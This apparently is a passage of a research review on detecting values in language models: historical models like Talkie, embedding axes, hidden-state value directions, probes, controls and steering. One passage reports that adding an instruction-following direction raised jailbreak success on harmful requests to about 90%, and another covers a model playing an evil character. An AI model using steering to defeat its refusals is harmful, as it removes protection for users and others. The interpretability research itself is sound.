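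Underwood and colleagues argue that the two tests suit different uses. A model that does well in the free-writing test can produce at least one plausible answer, which may be enough for a classroom chatbot. A good likelihood score would show that the model's probabilities follow those of the period's writing. A historian could then take a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measure the probability the model assigns to it for each date, country and kind of book. The resulting curve would resemble a series of association scores, but for whole sentences instead of single words. The researchers don't think any model they tested is accurate enough for this yet.

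### Claims about texts, writers and populations

Thierry Poibeau's *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026) argues that these models represent the surviving archive, with all its gaps, rather than past minds or populations. The paper proposes a "validity ladder" that separates claims about texts, about discourse (how people wrote and talked about a subject) and about populations. The results on women and careers show how much more evidence each step up the ladder requires.

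| Level | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | In Google Books, words for women moved closer to career words | The trend survives controls for word frequency and noise |
| Discourse | Writers came to link women with careers more often | Similar trends in other collections and kinds of writing, and with other seed words |
| Population | The public came to link women with careers more often | Repeated surveys or records of what people did |

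Some embedding results fail at the lowest level, such as the scores for anti-Black bias that partly reflected how rare certain names were. The weakening link between gender and areas of life supports conclusions at the level of discourse. Kozlowski and colleagues kept to about that level when they limited their conclusions to a "literary public".

Little evidence supports claims about populations. Most outside checks cover a single date or a small elite, and the long series of polls on feminine traits doesn't match the trends in text.

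A historical language model's answers are not, by themselves, stronger evidence of what people in the past thought than word embeddings are. PRAIRIE's *Call for PhD*, an advertisement for a research post on historical AI, calls embeddings "indirect proxies" and presents historical models as a way to simulate people's responses. But both are built from the same kind of archive, even if a first-person reply seems more direct. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026) criticises the developers of Talkie, a historical model, for relying on text that was easy to obtain instead of building a more representative collection. When Breen asked 70 copies of Talkie about themselves, the overwhelming majority described themselves as male, and surprisingly many said they lived in London.

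More interviews with the model can't fix this. If Talkie approves of something in 70% of its replies, a sample of 1,000 replies will usually come within about three percentage points of that figure. That margin applies only to Talkie's replies, so the public of 1930 could still have been evenly split. Chronologic tests whether a model's answer fits a certain kind of writer. Chronologic says that a model of ordinary people on the streets of 1850 would need a different benchmark, which would be very hard to build.

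A model can also change what people today believe about the past without being right about it. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people in the United States and Britain talk to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgements. Before and after, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people value being kind, honest, nice and good today, and how much people valued these things 100 years ago. Talking to Talkie lowered the average rating for 100 years ago from 5.49 to 4.66. With GPT-5.5, it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. The researchers state that such conversations don't establish what people in the past believed. If Talkie were harsher than the people of 1930, participants might have lowered their ratings just as much.

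Yakura and colleagues ask researchers to report any check of a model's opinions against evidence from the time. Researchers could do one such check with the questions that Yakura and colleagues adapted from old opinion polls, including a 1936 question about whether a married woman should earn money if her husband can support her. Talkie's training text ends too early for a direct comparison, but the text used for the 1946 version of Ranke-4B includes that year. Researchers could compare that version's answers with the public's, as long as its developers had removed newspaper reports of the poll results from the training text.

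### What Talkie's modern twin makes possible

When Talkie and GPT-5.5 give different moral judgements, the reason could be the age of their training text, but GPT-5.5 also had different post-training and is much more capable. Levine and colleagues therefore trained a twin of the Talkie base model on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. The twin has the same architecture and was trained with the same amount of computation, according to the developers' model list, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*.

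Diachronic embeddings also apply one training program to different bodies of text. Chronologic includes the twin in its likelihood test. The twin was right 18.2% of the time at filling gaps, compared with 39.5% for Talkie, 13.6% at choosing passages, compared with 24.9%, and 34.1% on knowledge, compared with 44.0%. A difference in size or computing budget can't explain Talkie's higher scores, so they most likely come from the training text.

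*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) makes a similar comparison in Polish, between a model with 107 million parameters trained on text from before 1918 and an existing modern model with 124 million. *Wieszcz-XIX* compares only base models, because post-training would add another difference. Different teams built the two models, so they are less closely matched than Talkie and its twin.

Comparing Talkie with its twin still doesn't isolate the effect of time, because Talkie learned from books, newspapers, patents and court cases, and its twin from web pages. Talkie's text is also full of scanning errors. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on uncorrected scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Yakura and colleagues note that no available model differs from a historical one only in its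 training cutoff. Developers could better isolate the effect of time by training another model on modern books and newspapers with scanning errors added.

Word frequency can mislead here as well. Suppose a researcher scores deference as the difference in log probability between "obey" and "defy" in the sentence "A child should always ___ her father", then repeats the test with "never" in place of "always".

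| | Talkie | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|
| "Obey" over "defy" after "always" | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| "Obey" over "defy" after "never" | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Difference | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the first row, Talkie's preference for "obey" is 1.5 higher than its twin's. But Talkie prefers "obey" almost as strongly when the sentence forbids obedience, probably because old books use the word more often, so the first row alone is poor evidence that Talkie favours obedience more. Subtracting the second row leaves a gap of only 0.2, which could also come from chance differences between two training runs. Training several more models with 13 billion parameters would be expensive, but Levine and colleagues have already trained smaller pairs on old and modern text, so a researcher could check whether the gap appears in those too.

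## Does the same arithmetic work on the hidden states of a language model?

Comparing how strongly two models expect the word "obey" uses only their output. A researcher who can download a model can also examine its hidden states, and one common way to do this closely resembles building a semantic axis. The resulting directions separate new texts to some extent, but it is harder to show that a direction named after a value measures only that value.

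### From seed words to example sentences

Yu and colleagues build a value direction in the same way as a gender axis, but from the hidden states of whole sentences instead of the vectors of single words:

v = (mean of h over A − mean of h over B) / ‖mean of h over A − mean of h over B‖

score(text) = v · h

Here h is a text's hidden state at one layer, A is a set of sentences that illustrate the value, and B is a set of contrasting sentences. Dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. Suppose the average hidden state is (5, 3) for sentences about authority and (2, −1) for the contrasting ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). A new text with hidden state (4, 2) scores 4.0, and one with (1, 2) scores 2.2, so the first is further towards the authority end.

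A word's position on a semantic axis is a cosine, but this score is a dot product, so a longer hidden state can get a higher score.

The newer methods resemble the older one because they draw on it. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, base their method partly on work by Gabriel Grand and colleagues, who placed words from a word embedding on axes such as the size of animals. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, reuse WEAT's 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant seed words. They trained a simple classifier to separate the words' hidden states in four language models. The resulting direction predicted people's pleasantness ratings for a separate list of words, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.87. So the old seed words still work for pleasantness, although other values may be harder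 to measure.

### Choosing a layer, a token and a contrast

The best layer varies between studies. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from hidden states, for ten values in six models. Probes on the middle layers agreed best with the ratings they were trained to predict. But in some of Yu's models, the directions kept getting better at separating texts up to the last layers.

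The choice of layer can reverse a result. Cho and colleagues scored the same sentences for moral goodness and for price in Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. The correlation between the two scores was 0.37 at layer 9 and −0.80 at layer 17. Someone who looked only at layer 9 could conclude that the model links goodness with expensive things, while layer 17 alone would suggest that it links goodness with cheap ones.

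Trying every layer and reporting the best one raises the risk of a false positive. If each of 32 layers had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 81% (1 − 0.95³²). Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real risk is lower, but researchers should still choose the layer using one set of texts and test it on another.

The result also depends on which token's hidden state is used. Yu and colleagues use the last token of each text, because these models read from left to right and only the last token can draw on the whole text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had to choose among the tokens that make up a single word. Their correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 come from the last token, while the first gave 0.37 to 0.71.

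The contrasting sentences determine what the direction measures. Yu and colleagues contrast scenarios about authority with scenarios in which someone breaks a social convention, so their direction mostly measures whether a text is about authority. A text that praises a mutiny and one that condemns it could score equally high on this direction. Cho and colleagues contrast good deeds with bad ones, so their direction measures whether a text describes something good.

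### When all the vectors point the same way

In many language models, hidden states point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. As a result, even unrelated words have high cosine similarity.

In the earlier toy example, "man" was (1, 0), "woman" was (0, 1) and "nurse" was (0.28, 0.96), which gave "nurse" a WEAT score of 0.68 towards "woman". If every vector also has a third entry of 10, the cosine between "nurse" and "woman" becomes 0.9996, the cosine between "nurse" and "man" becomes 0.9929, and the score falls to 0.007. WEAT's effect size would not change if all the scores shrank by the same proportion. But if the third entry for "woman" is 3 instead of 10, the cosine between "nurse" and "woman" falls to 0.974, so "nurse" now appears closer to "man", although the two entries that carry gender have not changed.

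Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, correct for this with a transformation called whitening:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here x is a word's original vector and μ is the average vector in a large sample. Subtracting μ removes what all the vectors share. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction, and multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) evens out this variation. Several transformations would do this, and the researchers use the one that changes the original vectors least.

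They ran the ten original WEAT tests on seven models before and after whitening. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Average cosine before | Average cosine after | Tests out of ten that gained or lost significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.013 | 3 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.040 | 1 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.002 | 5 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.001 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.001 | 5 |

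Across all seven models, 22 of the 70 results changed. Twelve stopped being statistically significant and 10 became significant. Eight of the 12 lost results came from the tests with Black and White names. The amount of anisotropy poorly predicts which models are affected, since RoBERTa had nearly as much as GPT-2 but only one of RoBERTa's results changed.

There is good evidence that whitening repairs the measure for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In the test that compares musical instruments with weapons, the effect size was −0.87 before whitening, as if weapons were more pleasant than instruments. After whitening it was 1.05, which is in the expected direction. The correlation between GPT-2's cosines and people's judgements of how related two words are also rose, from 0.263 to 0.620.

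For word2vec, which most of the historical studies use, the result of the same check fell slightly instead, from 0.686 to 0.661. The three results that word2vec lost after whitening, two about gender and one about race, could have been artefacts, but whitening might also have removed real information. The link between gender and careers hardly changed (1.89 before whitening and 1.81 after).

Value directions avoid the simplest form of the problem. If every hidden state contains the same extra vector c, then c cancels when we subtract one average from the other to get the direction v. A new text's score becomes v · h + v · c, and since v · c is the same for all texts, it doesn't change the order of the scores or the gaps between them. This is why Zhang, Wang and colleagues prefer projections to cosines. But c cancels only if it is the same for every text. A few entries of the hidden state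 that vary widely for reasons unrelated to the value can still dominate the score.

### Five moral foundations in fourteen models

Yu and colleagues ran the broadest test of moral directions. They used seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, each in a base and a post-trained version. For example sentences, they started with short scenarios that psychologists had written for Moral Foundations Theory. GPT-5-mini wrote more in the same style, and people checked them. This gave about 200 scenarios for each foundation and about 200 more on social conventions. The researchers did not use any of the Reddit test posts to build the directions.

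The base models' directions separated the posts only slightly. Across the 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the gap between the two groups of scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 times the typical spread within a group. Among the five foundations, the median gap was highest for authority, at 0.39, and lowest for loyalty, at 0.24. In a typical base model, a random post about authority scored higher than a random comparison post 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For loyalty, the figure was 56%.

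Even these figures are probably a little high, because they come from the layer that separated the posts best, and the researchers considered only layers where the difference had the expected sign. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the sign was wrong in a third of the layers.

Post-training affected the model families differently. It made the Llama directions more consistent. The share of layers with the wrong sign fell from 33% to 4% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 25% to 3% in the 70-billion one. Post-training also increased the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, separation fell for all five foundations, by 0.09 to 0.34.

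The comparison favours the base models because the researchers used the layer where the base version did best. A layer chosen for its high score in one model will tend to score lower in another, even when both are equally good on average. The increases in Llama and Mistral are therefore more convincing than the decreases in Qwen. When the researchers compared each version at its own best layer, the post-trained Qwen2.5 models usually did slightly worse or about the same.

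They also tested steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden states while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

They varied α in both directions, up to 20% of the typical length of a hidden state, and recorded how each model rated items on a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the rating rose almost linearly with α. The models kept their general abilities, since scores on a standard knowledge test never fell by more than 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked.

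The figure of 68 out of 70 is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any smooth relationship looks like a straight line over a short enough range. The researchers also searched all the layers for one where the rating moved the right way, which would often succeed with a random direction. The size of the effect is more informative. In the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, the steering slope for authority was less than a fifth of the slope for care. Post-training made Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B easier to steer and the Qwen models harder. In Llama-3.1-8B, the slope rose from 0.41 to 1.42, so the largest push moved a rating by about 0.28 points on a five-point scale instead of 0.08. These ratings don't show whether such a push would also change what the model does.

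### What the authority direction picks up

To find out what the directions consist of, Yu and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state into a few parts chosen from many thousands. They then looked up which web pages activate the parts closest to each direction. For authority, these parts responded to government regulations, descriptions of people's roles in a hierarchy, and the founding of institutions. One in Qwen2.5-7B responded to mentions of government and national leaders. A news report about a prime minister could therefore score high on authority even if it had nothing to do with obedience. Garg and colleagues' measure for Islam had the same problem with political titles.

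The direction also fails to distinguish authority from loyalty. When the researchers built directions from one foundation against another and applied them to the Reddit posts, the gap between loyalty and authority was between 0.06 and 0.27 in all 14 models. In the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.07, while the gap between sanctity and authority was 0.82. A high authority score in these models could equally reflect loyalty. The researchers think training that rewards compliance may have moved the two foundations closer together, but these were also close in the base models.

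The example sentences differ in tone as well. A standard sentiment program, which scores text from −1 to 1, gave the authority scenarios an average of −0.19, the loyalty scenarios 0.21 and the social conventions 0.01. The researchers point out that the moral scenarios are not all more negative than the conventions, so a single direction for negativity can't explain all five results. It could still explain part of the result for authority.

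### The same foundation with different examples

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, tested whether models have one general direction for morality or a separate one for each foundation. The study used three base models from the OLMo family and six foundations, with liberty as the sixth. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on 32 pairs of sentences, each made up of a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. The probe learns a weight for each entry of the hidden state, and these weights form the direction.

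In the smallest model, the six directions had an average cosine of 0.26 with each other, so they are clearly different but share something. Six probes trained in the same way for properties such as tense, topic and sentiment averaged only 0.013. This suggests that the shared part is related to morality, although Reblitz-Richardson notes that it could also be the emotional charge of moral sentences. Telling the two apart would require emotional sentences without moral content.

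The choice of contrasting sentences affected the cosines between probes more than the subject did. When the probes for six unrelated, non-moral properties all used one common set of neutral sentences instead of individual partners, their average cosine rose from 0.013 to 0.53. These properties then looked twice as closely related as the six moral foundations, because each property's direction included the difference from the same neutral sentences.

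Reblitz-Richardson and Yu's team both found loyalty close to authority, and fairness usually nearer to authority than to care. Neither found the division that Moral Foundations Theory predicts, with care and fairness on one side and loyalty, authority and sanctity on the other, though Reblitz-Richardson's test was too weak to rule it out. They disagree about sanctity, which Reblitz-Richardson often found grouped with care and Yu's team found far from everything else in 12 of 14 models.

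The most worrying result came when Reblitz-Richardson built a second set of directions for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, using 30 of the psychologists' original scenarios, five per foundation. The cosine between the two directions for the same foundation ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty, so the two authority directions are almost at right angles. Reblitz-Richardson takes some comfort from all six cosines being positive. With thousands of entries per vector, even 0.07 is more than we would expect from two random directions.

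But within each set, the directions for *different* foundations had average cosines of about 0.4 or more. An authority direction was therefore more similar to a care direction built from the same set of sentences than to the authority direction built from the other set. Psychologists treat this pattern as a warning that a score depends more on the method than on what it is supposed to measure. Some of this is noise from using only five scenarios, and the shared neutral sentences inflate the similarities within each set. A fair test would need two large sets of examples by different writers. Until such a test is done, two studies that each report an "authority direction" may not be measuring the same thing.

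### Good deeds and good grammar

Applying a direction to texts about other values can show whether it responds to something besides its own value. Zhang, Kang and colleagues did this for their ten values, which included patriotism, discipline, courage and rest. In all six models, the probes generally gave higher scores to texts about their own value than to texts about the other nine. But this test is easy when the values have as little in common as courage and rest.

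Cho and colleagues devised a harder test. They wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very bad to very good, such as selling fake cancer medicine or donating a kidney to a stranger. They made four versions of each, with more and more grammatical errors, which gave them 68 sentences in which moral goodness and grammatical correctness vary independently. People kept the two apart, and their ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of only 0.05.

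Many of the open models mixed up morality and grammar, but the larger closed models did not. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B, 0.40 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.39 in Qwen2.5 72B, so a larger model did not necessarily do better. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave an average grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water.

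The researchers then built directions for morality and for grammar and applied them to the same sentences. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the two scores reached 0.75 at layer 21, the layer where it was highest. The mixing went only one way, as the morality score depended on morality alone, while the grammar score depended on both. The model's ratings showed the same pattern:

| Qwen2.5 7B | Correlation with people's moral ratings | Correlation with people's grammar ratings |
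|---|---|---|
| Its moral ratings | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Its grammar ratings | 0.43 | 0.74 |

This is reassuring for anyone who wants to measure moral goodness, but worrying for work on other good qualities, because a direction for competence or loyalty might also pick up whether the examples describe nice people.

The usual checks did not reveal the problem. The researchers had confirmed that the grammar direction separated correct sentences from incorrect ones, and that none of their directions tracked the size of animals, the temperature of American states or the wetness of weather. The directions passed the second check because none of those properties is related to goodness. The mixing appeared only when the researchers varied a related kind of goodness.

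Because the 68 sentences describe only 17 actions, one or two unusual actions could strongly influence the results. Every model's test uses the same actions, so agreement between models doesn't remove this concern.

A second set of sentences replaced the grammatical errors with a cheap or expensive object in the background, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings, but at only 0.24 with the object's actual price. This result is harder to interpret because the prompt asked for the economic value of the whole sentence, and donating a kidney might reasonably seem more valuable than a watch. People rated only the grammar sentences, so we don't know how they would have rated these.

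### Could improbable sentences explain it?

Word frequency distorted the results of several of the historical studies, and a similar problem could arise here. Bad grammar is unusual in print, and sentences about terrible acts might be too. If a model gave low ratings to any sentence it assigned a low probability, its ratings of morality and grammar would be correlated even if it represented both perfectly.

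Cho and colleagues checked this with perplexity, a number that is higher the less probable a model finds a text. In Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity had a correlation of −0.589 with the grammar ratings but only −0.149 with the moral ratings. The part of the link between the ratings that perplexity can't account for is the partial correlation:

r(m, g | p) = (r_mg − r_mp r_gp) / √[(1 − r_mp²)(1 − r_gp²)]

Here m is morality, g is grammar and p is perplexity. With the published figures, the numerator is 0.46 − 0.09 = 0.37 and the result is about 0.47, so controlling for perplexity doesn't weaken the link. The paper reports the result as 0.0491 and highly significant. A correlation that small can't be highly significant with only 68 sentences, so the researchers evidently meant 0.491. They also rewrote the sentences and kept versions whose perplexity was about the same at every level of grammar. The correlation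 was still 0.40.

The corresponding check on van Loon and colleagues' tweets, by contrast, removed most of the apparent link with implicit bias.

The mixing doesn't seem to come from post-training either, because it also appeared in the base versions of the three models that the researchers checked. They suspect it arises because people use the word "good" for deeds, sentences and bargains.

### Repairing the ratings by ablation

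If moral information interferes with the grammar ratings, taking it out should improve them. Removing a direction from the hidden states is called ablation. Subtracting (v · h)v from a hidden state brings its score on v down to zero. This did not have a reliable effect, so Cho and colleagues subtracted twice as much:

h′ = h − 2(v · h)v

In the toy example, the text with the hidden state (4, 2) scored 4.0. Its new hidden state is (−0.8, −4.4), which scores −4.0, so the formula reverses the sign of the moral score instead of deleting the score.

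When the researchers applied this to the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, one layer at a time, the model got worse at judging morality, as it should. The correlation between its ratings and people's ratings of a separate set of moral scenarios fell from 0.92 to 0.68. But its ratings of grammar and economic value became more accurate. The correlation between its ratings of economic value and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Its judgements about unrelated things, such as the size of animals, did not change consistently.

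This is better evidence than the correlations alone, because it suggests that the model uses the moral information when it rates grammar. The size of the improvement is less certain, since it varied from layer to layer. Reversing the moral score should in principle replace one bias with the opposite one. The ratings probably improved instead because a change at a single layer only partly reverses the information.

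### Control tasks and shuffled labels

A historian can shuffle a corpus to see which results remain once the real patterns are gone. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a similar check for probes. A probe is itself a program that learns, so it may succeed by memorising the examples even if the hidden states don't represent the property.

Their example is a probe for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. "Walk" might always be an adjective. The language model can't have learned these labels, so the probe can only memorise them. The measure is

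selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose one probe gets 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task, while another gets 95% and 70%. The first has a selectivity of 5 points and the second has 25, so the second probe's result is better evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than more complex ones with similar accuracy.

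Researchers still use the method. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) calculates selectivity at each layer of modern language models, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) calculates it for part-of-speech probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether a probe has relied on irrelevant features. An early critique, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), objects that control tasks don't resemble real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so a probe does best by simply memorising the label for each word.

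Studies of values usually label whole sentences and test the probe on new ones, so the probe can't succeed by memorising a fixed label for each word. Many researchers therefore just shuffle the labels among the examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this with probes that sort hidden states from 13 models into three classes. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled labels, almost exactly the one-third expected by chance. In *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026), a probe for political party preferences outperformed both shuffled-label and random-direction controls.

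Passing this test is necessary but easy. If the labels are random, what the probe learns from one set of sentences can't help it with another, so its accuracy on new sentences must be close to chance. The test can expose mistakes such as using the test sentences to choose the best layer. But it can't show whether a probe for authority detects authority or just the word "boss", because shuffling the labels breaks their link with both.

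Better controls remove one relationship in the data and keep the others, as scrambling the words within each decade does for historical text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether probes could use a hidden state to predict if a model would solve a problem. A probe might do this just by detecting the state's position in the text, so the researchers shuffled the labels only among states from the same position, which kept each position's success rate. On a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1, the real probes scored an average of 0.284 higher than these controls in one model and 0.263 higher in another. A study of values could likewise shuffle labels among sentences on the same topic.

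Another option is to train a classifier on the text alone, as *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does with short sequences of letters. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's success is not evidence of anything beyond the wording. Reblitz-Richardson's earlier paper, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), makes the wording less useful to a classifier by pairing sentences that contain the same morally loaded verb, so that only the context makes one of them moral. On types of sentence that were not in the training data, the probe was right 85% of the time, compared with 60% for a classifier that used only the words. This 25-point difference is good evidence that hidden states contain moral information that individual words do not.

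The strictest comparison is with something that closely resembles morality. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) searched 14 models for attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens, that respond to moral content. The researchers chose the ten heads that responded most to one half of their moral sentence pairs, then compared those heads' responses to the other half with their responses to pairs about other kinds of norm. A ratio of 1 would mean that the heads responded equally to both, and the average was 1.04, 0.99 and 1.18 in three versions of the test. Even though the heads were chosen for responding strongly to moral pairs, no model had heads that were clearly specific to morality. Yu and colleagues studied directions rather than attention heads, but their directions also separated moral posts from the comparison posts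 only modestly.

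## Does a value found inside a model belong to the text or to the model?

An embedding trained on newspapers can place "foreigners" close to "violence", but it makes no decisions about how to treat foreigners. Its associations can only reflect the newspapers and, less directly, the people who wrote them. A language model also learns from text, but people then ask it to choose between job applicants or advise a patient. A value direction in its hidden states may record what other people have written, or it may affect what the model does.

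### From representing to favouring

If a direction in a model's hidden states separates texts about a value from other texts, and the study has good controls, it is reasonable to conclude that the model represents the value. This does not show that the model favours the value, because a model has to represent cruelty in order to recognise it. For example, a program that screens messages for bullying needs hidden states that differ between cruel and kind messages. The better it does this job, the clearer its cruelty direction is likely to be.

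*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) tested how well probes could recover people's moral judgements of texts from models' hidden states. Even in the best model, the probes recovered only about a quarter of the variation (an R² of 0.26). They generally did better on vices than on the matching virtues, probably because wrongdoing is easier to spot in a text, not because the models favour harm over care. A clearer representation of a value therefore doesn't necessarily mean a stronger preference for it.

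A model can also hold moral information that its judgements barely depend on. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* had 14 models complete the phrase "is a matter of" to name the kind of standard that applied to a situation. For all 14, the most probable answer matched the human label 81% to 92% of the time. When the researchers removed or exchanged the direction that carries this information in eight smaller models, the preference for the moral answer fell by only 2% to 11% in seven of them.

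An earlier study shows how easily researchers can slip from association to preference. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, wanted to know what models "think" about questions they decline to answer. They trained probes on harmless comparisons, such as whether "happy" or "sad" is more positive:

log [ p(a over b) / p(b over a) ] = θ · (h_a − h_b)

Here h_a and h_b are the hidden states of the two words, and θ is the direction the probe learns. The study then applied the probes to pairs such as Italy and Ethiopia, and concluded that Mistral, an open model from a French company, implicitly prefers Europe to Africa.

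The probes were good at predicting Mistral's answers to the harmless questions. But Mistral declined to answer the sensitive ones, so there were no answers to compare with the probes' predictions for those questions. If the training text often mentions African countries in reports of war and famine, their names will score as less positive, as they would in a word embedding. Before calling this a preference, we would need to know whether the score predicts something the model does, such as how it ranks scholarship applicants from different countries.

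### Starting from the model's own choices

Researchers can also start from a model's choices and look for a direction that predicts them. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly offered Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, a choice of two tasks. From these choices they calculated a score for how strongly it favoured each task. They trained a probe to predict the scores from the hidden state at the end of each task's description. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87. When the researchers left a whole topic out of the training data, the correlation on that topic was still 0.83.

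To check that the probe was not just responding to the subject of the task, researchers told Gemma to play an evil character. They compared 500 harmful replies with harmless replies on the same topics. The harmful replies normally scored 4.52 lower, but scored 1.15 higher when Gemma played the evil character. A second probe, trained on a separate program that only encodes the content of text, scored the harmful replies lower in both cases. The first probe's score therefore depends on more than the content of the reply, whereas a word's vector in a static embedding is the same whoever is speaking.

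Steering gave a similar result. The researchers added the direction to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. The probability of choosing a given task rose from about 0.01 when they steered most strongly against it to 0.99 when they steered most strongly towards it. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

This is much better evidence of favouring than a direction built from texts about a value, but it leaves open whose preference the direction represents. A probe trained on Gemma's ordinary choices also weakly predicted the evil character's choices (a correlation of 0.24), even though those choices had a slightly negative correlation with Gemma's ordinary ones. The direction seems to represent, at least in part, the preferences of whichever character the model is playing. A safety team that found a healthy-looking preference in the default assistant therefore could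 not assume that the direction meant the same thing after a user asked the model to play a villain.

The direction also separated true statements from false ones by 1.9 standard deviations, so it may reflect several kinds of "good" at once, as the grammar ratings did in Cho and colleagues' study.

### Values by default and values on request

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared the values a model expresses in ordinary replies with those it expresses when told to. They used ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including benevolence, power, tradition and conformity. They collected 26,334 questions that people had asked chatbots and had models answer each one twice, once with no special instruction and once with an instruction to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the replies by whether they expressed the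 value.

For each value, the researchers built a default direction from the ordinary replies and a prompted direction from the instructed ones, each time contrasting replies that expressed the value with replies that didn't. The two overlapped for every value but were not identical. To see what was left of the default direction, d, without the prompted direction, p, they calculated

d′ = d − [ (d · p) / (p · p) ] p

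If d is (2, 0) and p is (1, 1), the fraction is 1 and d′ is (1, −1), which is at right angles to p. They also adjusted p using d in the same way, then steered a model with all four directions. The table shows the increase in the target value for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged across five languages.

| Direction added | Questionnaire, 6-point scale | Free answers, 0–10 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.74 | 0.98 |
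| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Default, without the overlap | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Prompted, without the overlap | 1.62 | 0.52 |

Removing the overlap between the two directions eliminates most of the default direction's effect on the questionnaire but leaves most of the prompted direction's effect. In free answers, both directions lose about the same amount. The prompted direction's extra strength therefore appears mainly when the model rates itself on a fixed scale.

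Part of what the instruction adds is not specific to any one value. The researchers subtracted each default direction from the matching prompted one, and the ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.48. They then added the average difference to the hidden states of models given harmful requests and instructions to comply. On one standard set of requests, this raised the attack's success rate from 13.3% to 97.2% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 27.0% to 89.0% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

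If a researcher finds a direction for deference by telling a model to be deferential, that direction will therefore probably also capture general obedience to instructions. The hospital study described earlier had the same trouble separating respect for rank from instruction-following in behaviour.

Han and colleagues describe the default direction as reflecting values that the model learned in training. But the direction separates replies that express a value from replies that don't, and much of that difference could come from what users asked. For example, a question about locks will tend to get a reply about security. The method also produces a direction for each of the ten values, including benevolence and power, which conflict in Schwartz's theory. To find out which values the model favours, we would have to count how often it expresses each one when a question leaves room for several.

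### Flipping a choice

In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two reasonable courses of action in 224 short scenarios. Half set religious or traditional values against secular ones, and the other half set obedience against what the researchers call emancipative values, such as autonomy and equality.

In four open models, they built a direction for each of two contrasts from the hidden states behind the two responses, then measured how often adding it flipped the model's choice. The rate ranged from 50% to 100%, depending on the model and contrast. The table gives the results for obedience and the accuracy of a probe that predicted the choices from hidden states.

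| Model | Always guessing the commoner choice | Probe accuracy | Choices flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-9b-it | 90.0% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.7% | 68.3% | 76.0% |
| a-vibe | 55.0% | 78.3% | 88.0% |
| T-lite | 63.3% | 95.0% | 90.9% |

Didenko and colleagues say these results do not prove that the directions "naturally govern unprompted behavioral generation". An intervention can push a hidden state somewhere it would never go without it. Flipping a choice shows that the push can change the answer, but not that the model relies on that direction without the intervention. A better test would be to remove the direction and see whether the model's ordinary choices change.

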